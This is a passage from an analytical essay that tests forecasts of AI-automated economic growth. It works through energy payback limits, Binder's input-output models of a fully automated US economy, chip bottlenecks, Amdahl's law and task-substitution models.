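Pearce applied this to nuclear power. Replacing fossil fuels and meeting new demand by 2050 would have required nuclear capacity to grow by 10.5 percent a year, but a ten-year energy payback time limits growth to 10 percent. The formula is sound, but the ten years came from a 1985 source whose estimates for the same grade of ore ranged from 1.5 to 92 years. That ore was half as rich as the ore then in use. American plants also enriched uranium by a method that, by Pearce's figures, used at least 24 times as much electricity as centrifuges. We can infer little from this result about nuclear power built with modern methods.

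Solar power has better data. Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, put its energy payback time at about one year, depending on location. A panel takes the same energy to make wherever it is installed, but produces more in strong sun. For one type of Chinese-made rooftop system, pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada.

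The solar industry is currently well within the limit. According to IEA PVPS's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the world had more than 2,260 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2024, including 553 to 601 gigawatts added that year. If a system takes one year to produce the energy used to make it, making the new systems took about 29 percent of the energy that the world's solar systems produced that year.

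Yearly doubling would come much closer to the limit. The table shows how much of a solar fleet's output would go into building more of it.

| Energy payback time | Doubling every year | Every 2 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 years (India, 2021) | 30% | 15% | 6% |
| 1 year | 69% | 35% | 14% |
| 1.42 years (Canada, 2021) | 98% | 49% | 20% |
| 1.57 years (Binder's solar-powered economy) | 109% | 54% | 22% |

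Binder's figure, from *The AI industrial explosion*, is for an American economy that runs entirely on electricity from large solar farms. It is longer than the usual one-year figure partly because of how people count energy. Published payback times often count a unit of solar electricity as the fuel a power station would have burned to make it, perhaps two and a half units. That is reasonable while solar power replaces coal, but in an economy without fuel, a unit of electricity counts as only one unit. If makers of solar panels used only electricity, this change would reduce the energy counted as used and the energy counted as produced by the same proportion, so the payback time would stay at one year. If they used only heat from fuel, and electric heaters had to replace it unit for unit, the payback time would rise to two and a half years.

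By Binder's figure, a solar-powered economy can't double in less than 1.09 years, even if it uses all its electricity to build solar farms. That conflicts with Forethought's doubling time of a year or less, unless the economy also uses other energy sources or makes its panels with less energy. Other links that use their own output have the same kind of limit, but Binder finds that their limits allow much faster doubling. For example, a steel industry could make everything needed to replace itself, including the steel, in about three weeks.

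Delays tighten the energy limit in the same way as the growth rate of capital. Energy that goes into a panel six months before the panel produces any power comes from a smaller fleet. Putting one divided by the payback time in place of a in the delay formula gives

growth limit = W(T / payback time) / T.

With Binder's 1.57 years and an average wait of six months, the shortest possible doubling time rises from 1.09 years to 1.4.

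Doubling time also depends on when a plant uses energy during its life. *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners* (Kessides and Wade, 2011) compares coal and wind plants that each return six times the energy put into them over 30 years. Coal plants use most of that energy while running and take 0.15 years to produce as much energy as their construction used. Wind turbines use most of it at the start and take 3.39 years. If each industry reinvests a fifth of its output, wind power doubles every 28.5 years and coal power every 1.3 years, even though coal plants take four years to license and build.

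The wind figures came from a 2002 study of Japanese plants and were out of date even in 2011, as Kessides and Wade acknowledge. Their coal doubling time is also somewhat too short, because they treated the four years as an average. If every plant took exactly four years, the delay formula would give a doubling time of about two years. But the comparison still shows that lifetime energy return, the figure usually quoted in energy debates, doesn't determine how fast an industry can grow.

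Below the limit, faster growth leaves less energy for other uses now but more later. In *Energy payback for energy systems ensembles during growth*, Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010) identify a critical growth rate, at which a fleet supplies no net energy, and a lower rate that maximises net energy production at a chosen future date. With a one-year payback and no delay, the best rate for five years ahead is 0.8 per year. This leaves only a fifth of the fleet's output for other uses at the start, but after five years that fifth is eleven times the fleet's entire original output.

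For a while, an energy industry can grow faster than its own output allows if something else powers its factories. A small solar industry could double every six months on electricity from coal and gas, though it would use more energy than it produced the whole time. It could not keep up that pace once it supplied most of the energy. A scenario that relies on outside power should specify how much comes from older plants, and for how many years.

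## Testing growth claims across a whole economy

The energy limit applies to one industry, and the one-sector model lumps robots, factories and mines together. In a real chain, the steel industry can grow only as fast as it gets new furnaces, and furnace makers need steel. Input-output analysis, which Leontief developed in the 1930s, handles all such dependencies at once.

### What the tables record

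Statisticians make an input-output table by asking businesses what they buy and from whom, then adding up the answers by industry. Binder explains that in the United States, the Census Bureau runs the survey every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the results, the latest of which cover 2017. Dividing an industry's purchases of each input by the industry's output gives its recipe. If carmakers bought $30 billion of steel to make $600 billion of cars, their recipe would include 5 cents of steel per dollar of car.

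The recipes cover only what production uses up. A growth calculation also needs figures for the buildings and machines each industry must have in place per dollar of yearly output, and for how fast they wear out. Companion tables supply these figures.

The method assumes that recipes stay fixed as the economy grows. That assumption has worked well at least once. According to Binder, a 1945 projection from Leontief's tables came within a couple of percentage points of the steel the United States needed in 1950. But the American economy changed far less in those five years than an economy that doubles every year would.

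### A two-sector economy by hand

Suppose an economy makes only machines and materials, with these invented recipes:

| To make one unit a year of | Materials used up per year | Machines needed in place |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.4 | 1 |
| Materials | 0.2 | 2 |

One machine in ten wears out each year, and all output goes back into production. Let x be the number of machines made per year and y the units of materials. The materials have to cover both recipes:

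y = 0.4x + 0.2y, so y = 0.5x.

The machines in place must number x for making machines and 2y for making materials, which adds up to 2x. If this stock is to grow at rate g while a tenth of it wears out, the year's new machines must satisfy

x = (g + 0.1) × 2x, so g = 0.4.

The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.4, or 1.7 years. Since x cancels, the growth rate depends only on the recipes, not on the size of the economy. The economy sustains this rate when it has two machines for every unit of materials.

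With 200 machines in place, growth is fastest when each sector has 100. Together they make 100 machines and 50 units of materials a year. Twenty of the new machines replace worn-out ones, and the other 80 enlarge the stock by 40 percent a year. With 120 machines in the machine factories, the remaining 80 produce enough materials for only 80 new machines, so the growth rate falls to 30 percent. The rate is also 30 percent with 80 machines in the machine factories, because they can make only 80 new machines a year.

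Real economies start with a different mix, because they serve consumers. Suppose only 40 of the 200 machines are in machine factories, and consumers take most of the materials. The economy then makes 40 machines a year, of which 20 are replacements, so it grows at a rate of 0.1 a year. To grow as fast as possible, the owners would send every new machine to the machine factories and let the materials plants run down. The machine factories would then expand at 0.9 a year, more than twice the maximum rate for the whole economy, by using materials that had gone to consumers. After 1.4 years, consumers would get nothing, the machines would be split evenly between machine factories and materials plants, and growth would settle at 0.4 a year. The stock of machines would double after 2.3 years and double again 1.7 years later.

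### The same problem with hundreds of sectors

For any number of sectors, the two equations become one:

x = A x + D x + g K x.

Here x is a list of every sector's yearly output. A holds the inputs each sector uses up per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and K the capital each sector needs in place. So output covers materials, replacement and growth, with nothing left for consumers. With I as the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged, this rearranges to

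(I − A − D)⁻¹ K x = (1/g) x.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The maximum growth rate is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix on the left, and the corresponding eigenvector gives the mix of output. In the two-sector example, K has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), the largest eigenvalue of the matrix on the left is 2.5, and g is again 0.4. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, an economy whose sectors all depend on one another has exactly one such mix with positive output in every sector.

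Published tables record one average method per industry, so the choice between production methods in von Neumann's original problem disappears.

Delays make the equation harder to solve because K then depends on g. Capital that enters use after a delay of L years must be larger by a factor of e^(gL), as in the one-sector formula. A computer starts with a trial value of g, solves the equation for a new value, and repeats with that value until g stops changing.

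### Binder's result for the United States

Part 1 of *The AI industrial explosion* solves this problem for 398 sectors of the American economy. Binder adds roads, water systems and public power plants to the private capital stock, raising it from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. In the model, every industry keeps its 2017 methods, except that machines do all the work.

Two extra sectors supply the labour. A $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers. A server with eight AI chips, together with its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

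The table adds one cost at a time. "Emergency use" means that plants run day and night, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. The last column assumes they never stop.

| Costs included | Growth per year, current use | Growth per year, emergency use | Doubling time, emergency use (years) | Growth per year, no stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 | 1.26 |
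| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| Delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| Saving less than everything | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the "emergency use" and "no stops" rows. A scenario can be tested against these rows. If its industry doubles every three months, g is 2.8, more than twice the highest figure that includes the cost of robots. The scenario therefore also needs faster production methods, the subject of Binder's Part 3.

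Replacing workers slows growth only slightly at the central prices. But if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth at emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.5. Binder wrote in a later essay that a tenfold increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The row for mining and fuel assumes that extraction needs twice as much capital as today. This seems high enough for metals but not for oil. Binder estimates that doubling the economy's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the roughly 1,500 billion barrels still recoverable, and that a fivefold increase would need more oil than there is. The economy would therefore have to change its energy supply within about two doublings. At projected 2030 costs, nuclear power lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.50, and solar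 power with four hours of batteries lowers it to 0.45. Both figures are well below the 0.70 in the table, even before any delays. If the scenario's economy would run on solar power, its doubling time should therefore be closer to two years than one.

The delays average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. An average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. If the delays averaged six months for equipment and two years for buildings, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, even without the mining costs. It wouldn't fall further, because buildings make up only about half of the capital.

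The largest reduction in the growth rate comes from people consuming some output instead of reinvesting it. Binder uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consumption today against more consumption later, and gets a little over half the maximum rate. He offers this as an illustration, because nobody knows how much people would save when capital can double in a year. Competition might push saving up. If two equal countries can each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces more than twice as much as the second after two years.

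The growing economy's mix is very different from today's:

| Sector | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth | Increase in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16-fold |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11-fold |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6.4-fold |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 5.8-fold |
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4.1-fold |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3.4-fold |
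| Robots | – | 1.4% | – |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% | – |

These are shares, so output must increase by even more if the economy has grown. If the economy has doubled by the time it reaches this mix, machinery output is about 31 times today's. A scenario with a booming robot industry and an ordinary machine-tool industry has the proportions wrong, because robots are a small part of what has to expand.

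### A simple model of the start

The maximum rate applies once the economy has the right mix. Part 2 of *The AI industrial explosion*, which Binder posted on LessWrong, examines how long it takes to reach that mix, starting with a model small enough to solve by hand.

Suppose today's economy produces Y a year and stays that size. Investors put a share s of its output into a new, fully automated sector, which starts with no capital and reinvests everything it makes. Its capital C then follows

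change in C per year = gC + sY,

and the solution is

C = (sY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

If it takes v units of capital to produce one unit of output a year, the new sector produces C / v. Total output has doubled when this equals Y, which means C = vY. Putting that into the solution gives

time to first doubling = ln(1 + gv/s) / g.

The table gives the result in years, with v at 3 for illustration.

| Share invested (s) | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 0.9 |
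|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 8.8 |

Investing 130 times as much shortens the wait by a factor of only about three, because s is inside the logarithm. Doubling g matters much more. Binder's own results are waits of about five years at 13 percent and about twelve years at 0.1 percent.

About 13 percent of American output goes into buildings and equipment, including housing, and Binder treats this as an upper bound on the share that could be diverted. Even that is optimistic, because most of this investment replaces worn-out buildings and equipment, and an economy that diverted all of it would start to shrink. If 5 percent of output is diverted instead, the first doubling takes a year and a half longer.

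Choosing a lower v, the ratio of capital to annual output, has the opposite effect and shortens the first doubling. A v of three years is plausible for today's economy, but a sector that reinvests everything and grows at 0.6 a year must produce 0.6 of its capital each year, so its v is 1 / 0.6, or 1.7 years. With that value and 13 percent invested, the first doubling takes 3.6 years instead of 4.5.

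### The start, industry by industry

Binder's full model replaces the old and new economies with 71 sectors, each starting with the capital it has today. A computer searches for the investment plan that moves the economy to its fastest-growing mix as quickly as possible. The plan can leave factories idle, but it cannot reduce anybody's consumption below today's level. The product the planner wants in the end matters little because, over a long enough period, the best way to get more of almost anything is to move to the fastest-growing mix first and switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, after the driver who goes out of the way to reach a motorway.

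Machinery and metals double within months, as the machine factories did in the two-sector example, because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors because they are already a large part of the economy, which leaves less to redirect, and because power plants need a lot of capital. Since everything uses energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the whole economy.

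| Utilities output | Years, current use | Years, emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

At current use, the successive doublings take 4.3, 1.9 and 1.5 years, compared with 1.3 years at this model's maximum growth rate. The first doubling is slow mainly because so little of today's output can be used for growth. Even if people are willing to save more, the economy can't turn haircuts and restaurant meals into turbines. By the time utilities have doubled, the machinery and metal industries are many times larger, and their output speeds up the second doubling.

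Part of the speed-up comes from the assumption that consumption stays at today's level while output rises, which leaves a growing share of output for investment. In the emergency-use run, that share passes 60 percent by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for that long, and also ran the model with a cap on the share invested. The figures below, all at emergency use, are years until utilities double, with the additional years until they double again in brackets.

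| Share of output invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 2.6 (1.9) | 4.3 (2.3) | 5.8 (2.6) |
| Up to 30% | 3.8 (2.8) | 5.3 (3.2) | 6.7 (over 3.3) |

The second doubling is still faster, but by less than before. Binder thinks the first doubling would probably take four to five years. That estimate already assumes that factories run day and night and that people save more than they do now. If Americans kept consuming about four-fifths of what they produce, the first doubling would take nearly six years even without any delay.

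Saving more than about 70 percent of output does not speed up growth, because the factories that make capital goods are then the limit. Tearing down unneeded buildings for parts saves a few months at most, because much of the surplus capital is housing, which people are living in and which contains little that could be used in a steel mill.

### Are dollars a good measure of physical goods?

Although the tables are in dollars, in one respect the growth rate doesn't depend on prices. At 2017 prices, a dollar's worth of steel is a fixed weight of steel, and changing the unit doesn't change the growth rate. If the two-sector economy measured materials in units half as large, a machine would use up 0.8 units instead of 0.4, and each unit would need one machine instead of two. The growth rate would still be 0.4 a year. Falling prices during a boom don't affect the result either, because Binder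 counts goods and doesn't try to forecast GDP.

Dollar figures mislead when a price includes something other than the product. Binder also calculated growth rates for 18 rich countries, assuming free labour and using coarser tables. Most fall between 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France, but Ireland's is 1.14. Multinational companies book profits in Ireland from factories elsewhere, which makes Irish capital look extraordinarily productive, so Binder excludes Ireland. A smaller version of the same error could affect any industry whose prices include large payments for patents or brands. But countries with different tax rules and industries have similar results, which suggests that the error doesn't distort the American total by much.

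A dollar of an industry's sales can also represent different goods for different buyers. The electronics industry sells both phones and factory controls, and counting them as one product in a table implies that a plant built to make phones can also make factory controls.

### Full automation is an assumption

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. A reader who reposted the interview wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible, "but say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, and Binder concedes most of it in Part 1. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which may be right but is "a claim about technology rather than economics". Agreement among studies doesn't help establish the likelihood, because the estimates Binder cites in support,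 such as those in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), also assume full automation.

Binder has a reply for the case where automation is nearly complete. By the same arithmetic as the closure formula, if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labour. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, that takes about five years, and he expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. The reply is weaker for the start of the growth, because retraining a displaced shop assistant as a chip-plant engineer could take longer than production takes to double.

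### Can an average hide one irreplaceable machine?

The model is less detailed than its 398 sectors suggest. Each sector has its own recipe, but figures for capital per dollar of output exist for only about 70 broader industries, so each sector uses its industry's figure. Binder's robot industry is a blend of machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment. Such a model can't represent a shortage of precision gears, although gears would limit humanoid production within a few years if their supply grew slowly.

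Binder's free-labour rate rises from 0.57 with 71 sectors to 0.61 with 398, although one might expect a finer table to reveal more obstacles and lower the growth rate. It rises because a finer table lets the economy concentrate on the parts of each industry that help it grow. But the capital figures are no finer, so the comparison can't rule out a small sub-industry with unusually slow or expensive equipment.

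How much a small, scarce input can matter depends on how long people have to adjust. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) compares the two extremes. In the long run, when producers can reorganise, the loss from a disrupted input is proportional to the amount spent on that input. In the short run, when every production recipe is fixed, the loss is proportional to the value of all the final goods that depend on the input, directly or indirectly. If a basic chip accounts for 1 percent of an economy's costs and its supply falls by 20 percent, the economy loses around 0.2 percent of output in the long run, but in the short run it loses 20 percent of every product that needs the chip.

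Their short run is deliberately extreme. In a seminar recorded in the Hoover Institution's *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2024), Jackson explains that it has no inventories or price changes, and nobody can bid scarce chips away from less valuable uses. He compares it to a sudden power cut. The model covers lost supply, while a fast-growing chain would face supply that grows too slowly, but the same reasoning applies. The damage from an input that falls behind depends on what relies on it until producers find a way around the shortage, and then on what the input costs.

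### The dispute over advanced chips

This distinction helps with a disagreement in the comments under Part 1. A commenter suggested that the main bottleneck to doubling the economy's capital might be doubling production of cutting-edge chips, which could be tricky to do every year with current technology. The commenter still expected fast growth but thought the question deserved analysis.

Binder, writing as djbinder, answered that how fast the economy can grow from today's starting point is a separate question from how fast it could grow once it has the right mix. Part 1 addresses the second question, and he saw no bottleneck there because chips are "just not that large a fraction of the physical capital required" and a longer lead time only means having more production under way. He also doubted that chips would limit growth from today's starting point, but said that he hadn't investigated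 it in detail and that a chip shortage might be hidden within a larger sector. The commenter replied that everything depends on whether much more spending can really speed up a very complex industry with long lead times, and that chips might become the limit at the fourth doubling rather than the first.

Binder's argument from cost is sound for steady growth. Even if all computing and robots cost ten times as much, the economy in his model would double in a year and a half at emergency use. A component's small share of capital is much weaker evidence about the start, when a missing chip can idle a robot worth many times the chip's price. The commenter has the better argument about the start, and Binder can't use his model to rebut it because the model groups chips with other electronics.

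The argument that one type of machine could hold back chip production rests on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If their output had to double every year, it would grow sixteenfold in four years. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* doubts that AI would speed up chip production much, and suggests ruling it out as a way for AI to rapidly improve itself. However, its scenario has AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed. Binder assumes more, since robots could also build and staff the suppliers' factories.

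In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that shortages of skilled workers restrict how much computing power chip makers can add by 2034, though they consider a significant expansion plausible. This is mildly encouraging for a scenario that begins with full automation, since such a scenario assumes that AI can fill the shortage, but it's a reason to expect delay in one where AI can't yet do the work of an experienced chip engineer.

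Deciding the dispute first requires an estimate of how many advanced chips the build-out needs, which can be derived from Binder's assumptions. A server with eight chips has about 30 times the estimated computing power of a brain, so it can control about 30 robots. The model's robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year at emergency use, which takes about 5 million chips. It reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year, and 300 million robots would take 80 million chips. AI that replaces office workers would need more chips. If controlling a robot takes ten times as much computing as Binder assumes, the figures for robots rise to 50 million and 800 million chips. Measuring how much computing capable robots actually use would narrow this range a great deal.

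The next step is to estimate how fast the supply of advanced chips can grow, which depends on the lithography makers and on the firms that sell them mirrors and lasers. Factories under construction and past expansions are better evidence than sales targets. Suppose advanced chip production doubles every two years while the rest of the economy grows at 0.59 a year. If the initial supply is twice what the chain needs, the crossing formula for scarce inputs implies that chips become the limit after about three years. If it is ten times what the chain needs, they become the limit after about nine and a half. Chatbots and other services already use many advanced chips, so the starting surplus depends partly on how many of those chips their owners would give up.

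It also matters whether robots can run on older kinds of chip. Another commenter pointed out that EUV machines may be hard to multiply, while plants for less advanced chips are not. If robots can use those chips, with more silicon and electricity, the shortage becomes a higher cost, and Binder's argument applies. A trial with current robot software could test this now.

Binder could test part of it within the model by giving chips their own sector. He said this should be easy and added it to his to-do list. Advanced chips and lithography machines would each need a separate row with its own capital and delays, because an average over all chip plants could again hide the lithography machines.

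## How much faster methods change the result

Advanced AI may speed up some links in a build-out chain and not others. A scenario's author can answer almost any bottleneck by saying that AI would speed everything up, so that claim needs checking for each lead time on the critical path. The check should establish which part of the lead time AI would shorten, by what factor, and how much time would remain.

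Amdahl's law is the general form of the earlier calculation for robot crews at a single factory. It comes from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. If a share p of a path becomes s times faster, then

new time = old time × (1 − p + p / s).

If the steps that take up 90 percent of the 42-month path to the first robots become ten times faster, the path shrinks to 42 × (0.1 + 0.09), or about 8 months, a saving of 34 months. If those steps become a hundred times faster, the path shrinks to 4.6 months, which saves only 3.4 more. No speed-up of those steps can bring the path below 4.2 months, because the other steps still take that long.

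The 4.2 months can shrink too, if the remaining steps can be redesigned or skipped. A builder who can't make concrete harden faster might bolt together a steel frame instead. A company facing a two-year permit might buy a site that already has one. If such changes cut the remaining steps to one month, the path takes 4.8 months and the new floor is one month. Each change is a specific claim that readers can check, unlike "AI will find a way". The forward pass is worth redoing afterwards, because a slow step on another path may have become critical.

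Binder chooses speed-ups link by link. Part 3 of *The AI industrial explosion* removes all the time that permits and paperwork take, and shortens physical steps to about the fastest that anyone has demonstrated:

| Delay | Today | With AI and robot crews |
|---|---|---|
| Processing an advanced chip wafer | 90 days | 3 times faster |
| Bringing new metal works, refineries and chip plants into service | Varies | About 3 times faster |
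| Shipping | Varies | 1.3 to 3 times faster |
| A farm's production cycle | 60 days | A fifth shorter |
| Curing precast concrete | 2 weeks | No change |

These factors are guesses, but they are much smaller than the tenfold or hundredfold speed-ups that scenarios often apply to everything.

### When some tasks stay slow

Economists have a version of Amdahl's law for output instead of time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions. At one, unlimited output of a single task would be enough to make total output unlimited. If tasks with a share c of all costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

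(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

When σ is 0.5, this equals Amdahl's limit. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes slow tasks limit output more. At that value, making software infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1 percent, since software is about 2 percent of the American economy. Making all cognitive work infinitely productive, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than 20 percent.

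Jones and Tonetti find that the share of income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, although computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily substitute for everything else, their share should have risen. They also estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87 percent of the growth in American business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

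That estimate is also uncertain because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If machines took over tasks at half the pace that ChatGPT's answers imply, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In the model's simulations of the future, if automation continues as it has across American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be at today's growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. Simulated incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

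Binder replies that production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers if people must still do one task in 20, whereas the formula above gives a factor of only 3.6 for the same case. The figures differ because the formula leaves people idle once machines take over their tasks, while Binder moves them to the remaining tasks, which then have 20 times as many workers. The table shows how much output can grow if people start out doing all the tasks, every task matters equally, and machines become infinitely productive at 19 out of 20.

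| | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers do the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | No growth | 20-fold |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |

Binder's twentyfold figure therefore rests on a conservative assumption about substitution and an optimistic one about retraining. Jones and Tonetti's simulations also let workers move freely, so the timing of automation explains more of the difference between the two forecasts than retraining does. In Jones and Tonetti's data, machines take over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, reducing those tasks to a twentieth would take about 175 years, although the pace picks up in their simulations. Binder's calculation starts after AI can do the work. In a comment, djbinder adds that it assumes the research behind AI and robot workers is finished and that these workers need about as much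 computing as a human brain. If they needed a thousand times more, he thinks growth could suffer badly, though not for long.

The two also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people may go on doing for decades, such as caring for a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. Those tasks could hold back GDP growth, but a robot factory needs none of them. Another of their examples, rewiring a renovated building, is much closer to the work of a build-out. To test a scenario, one should list the human tasks in its chain, not those in the whole economy.

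Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The post predicts general-purpose robots around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The post is right that the arrival of such robots accounts for most of the disagreement. But σ matters as much for gears or electricity as for people. The difference is that a chain can relieve a shortage of gears by building more gear factories, which it can't do for people. Bayesian Investor also expects weak links after 2030, mostly physical ones such as energy.

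Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. So even after most of a scenario's chain has been automated, most of the gain may be still to come.

### Choosing methods that suit robots

In Binder's baseline, robots work in workplaces designed for people, and the fully automated economy doubles roughly once a year. Part 3 covers how much faster the economy could grow if its methods were chosen again, using only those that exist or once existed.

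The simplest change is to stop building things that only workers need. A mine run by machines doesn't need offices, a payroll department or trucks with driver's cabs. Leaving these out raises the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 1.15 a year, before accounting for delays. Leaving out offices saves the most.

Another change is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Roughly, a machine costs its owner each year

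price × (interest rate + 1 / lifetime).

Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, and another costs $60 and lasts ten. At 5 percent interest, the durable machine costs $8.30 a year and the cheap one $9. But if the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year, doubling annually, money tied up in a machine could earn about 70 percent a year elsewhere. The durable machine then costs $73 a year and the cheap one $48. The economy would be a billion times larger by the time the durable machine wears out, so the machine's later decades of service are worth almost nothing.

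Cheap labour also makes old methods more attractive. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of today's wage. A 1947 steel mill used far more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, so it could be the better choice when labour is this cheap. Binder found 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare across decades, then used a computer to select the best method for each from American data for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. The selected methods were mostly the oldest ones for heavy materials and those of 1987 for machinery.

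The results below assume that plants run day and night and that AI shortens delays as described earlier.

| Changes to today's methods | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing built only for workers | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| The same, plus better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour per machine | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 |
| Nothing built only for workers, plus old methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 |
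| Old methods for all 97 industries, nothing built only for workers, better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 |

Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. He is most confident about the effect of removing what only workers need. He warns against taking the figures for using more labour per machine too seriously, because they extrapolate from small wage changes to a collapse in the cost of labour. The more ambitious figures for short-lived equipment depend on limits to how much cheaper each kind could be made, which the AI model Claude estimated without any measurements. The evidence for the old methods is stronger for goods counted in tonnes or kilowatt-hours than for machinery, which Binder had to compare by inflation-adjusted sales.

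A scenario with a nine-month doubling time therefore relies on the best-supported change, while one with a five-month doubling time needs nearly all of the changes to work at once.

Estimates differ most on how much better management would raise output. Binder notes that the best tenth of factories in a typical industry get at least 50 percent more from their inputs than the average factory, and assumes that AI could close only about a third of the gap. Forethought's note on the industrial explosion estimates that AI directing human workers would be enough to raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over. It multiplies a factor of two for better workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who switch to manual jobs. This seems too high for a build-out, because more and better workers can't get ten times as much steel from a mill whose furnaces are already full.

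All of Binder's figures also assume that the economy reinvests everything. If people saved only as much as in his model of consumer choice, the doubling time would rise from four to eight months to roughly eight to fifteen. The figures also apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries. In the simple model of the start, with 13 percent of output going into the new sector and a growth rate of 1.28, total output takes 1.7 years to double for the first time, three times as long as the steady doubling time. This assumes that the redesigned equipment is on sale from the first day.

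### Growth that speeds itself up

Each change so far has raised the growth rate once. But costs also tend to fall as an industry produces more, and if robots become twice as easy to make, a chain of robots building robots could grow twice as fast. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The figure is about three for the economy as a whole, between two and ten in energy, and only 0.2 for computer chips, a well-known exception. The investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish its raw data, puts it at one for robots. Forethought concludes that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

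If the growth rate doubles every n doublings of the stock, it has become k times as fast when the stock is k^n times its original size. With an initial growth rate g₀, reaching that point takes

(n / g₀) × (1 − 1/k) years.

The table starts from one doubling a year and shows when the stock would be doubling every month, with k equal to 12.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles (n) | Years until monthly doubling | Growth in the stock by then |
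|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 12-fold |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1,700-fold |
| 5 | 6.6 | 250,000-fold |
| 10 | 13.2 | 62-billion-fold |

Forethought estimates that the Earth could support about 100 trillion humanoid robots if they ran on 5 percent of its sunlight. Starting from 100,000 robots, the growth in the last row would far exceed that number, so a chain with a learning rate as low as that of some energy industries would hit the sunlight limit before it reached monthly doubling. The other rows stay within the limit. A scenario with accelerating growth should therefore include an explicit assumption about how fast robots get cheaper, since the plausible range changes the timing by more than five years.

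The formula also leaves out delays. If a chain doubles every year with an average wait of six months, and its capital then becomes 16 times cheaper, dividing the doubling time by 16 would give about three weeks. A formula that includes the delay gives a doubling time of 2.6 months.

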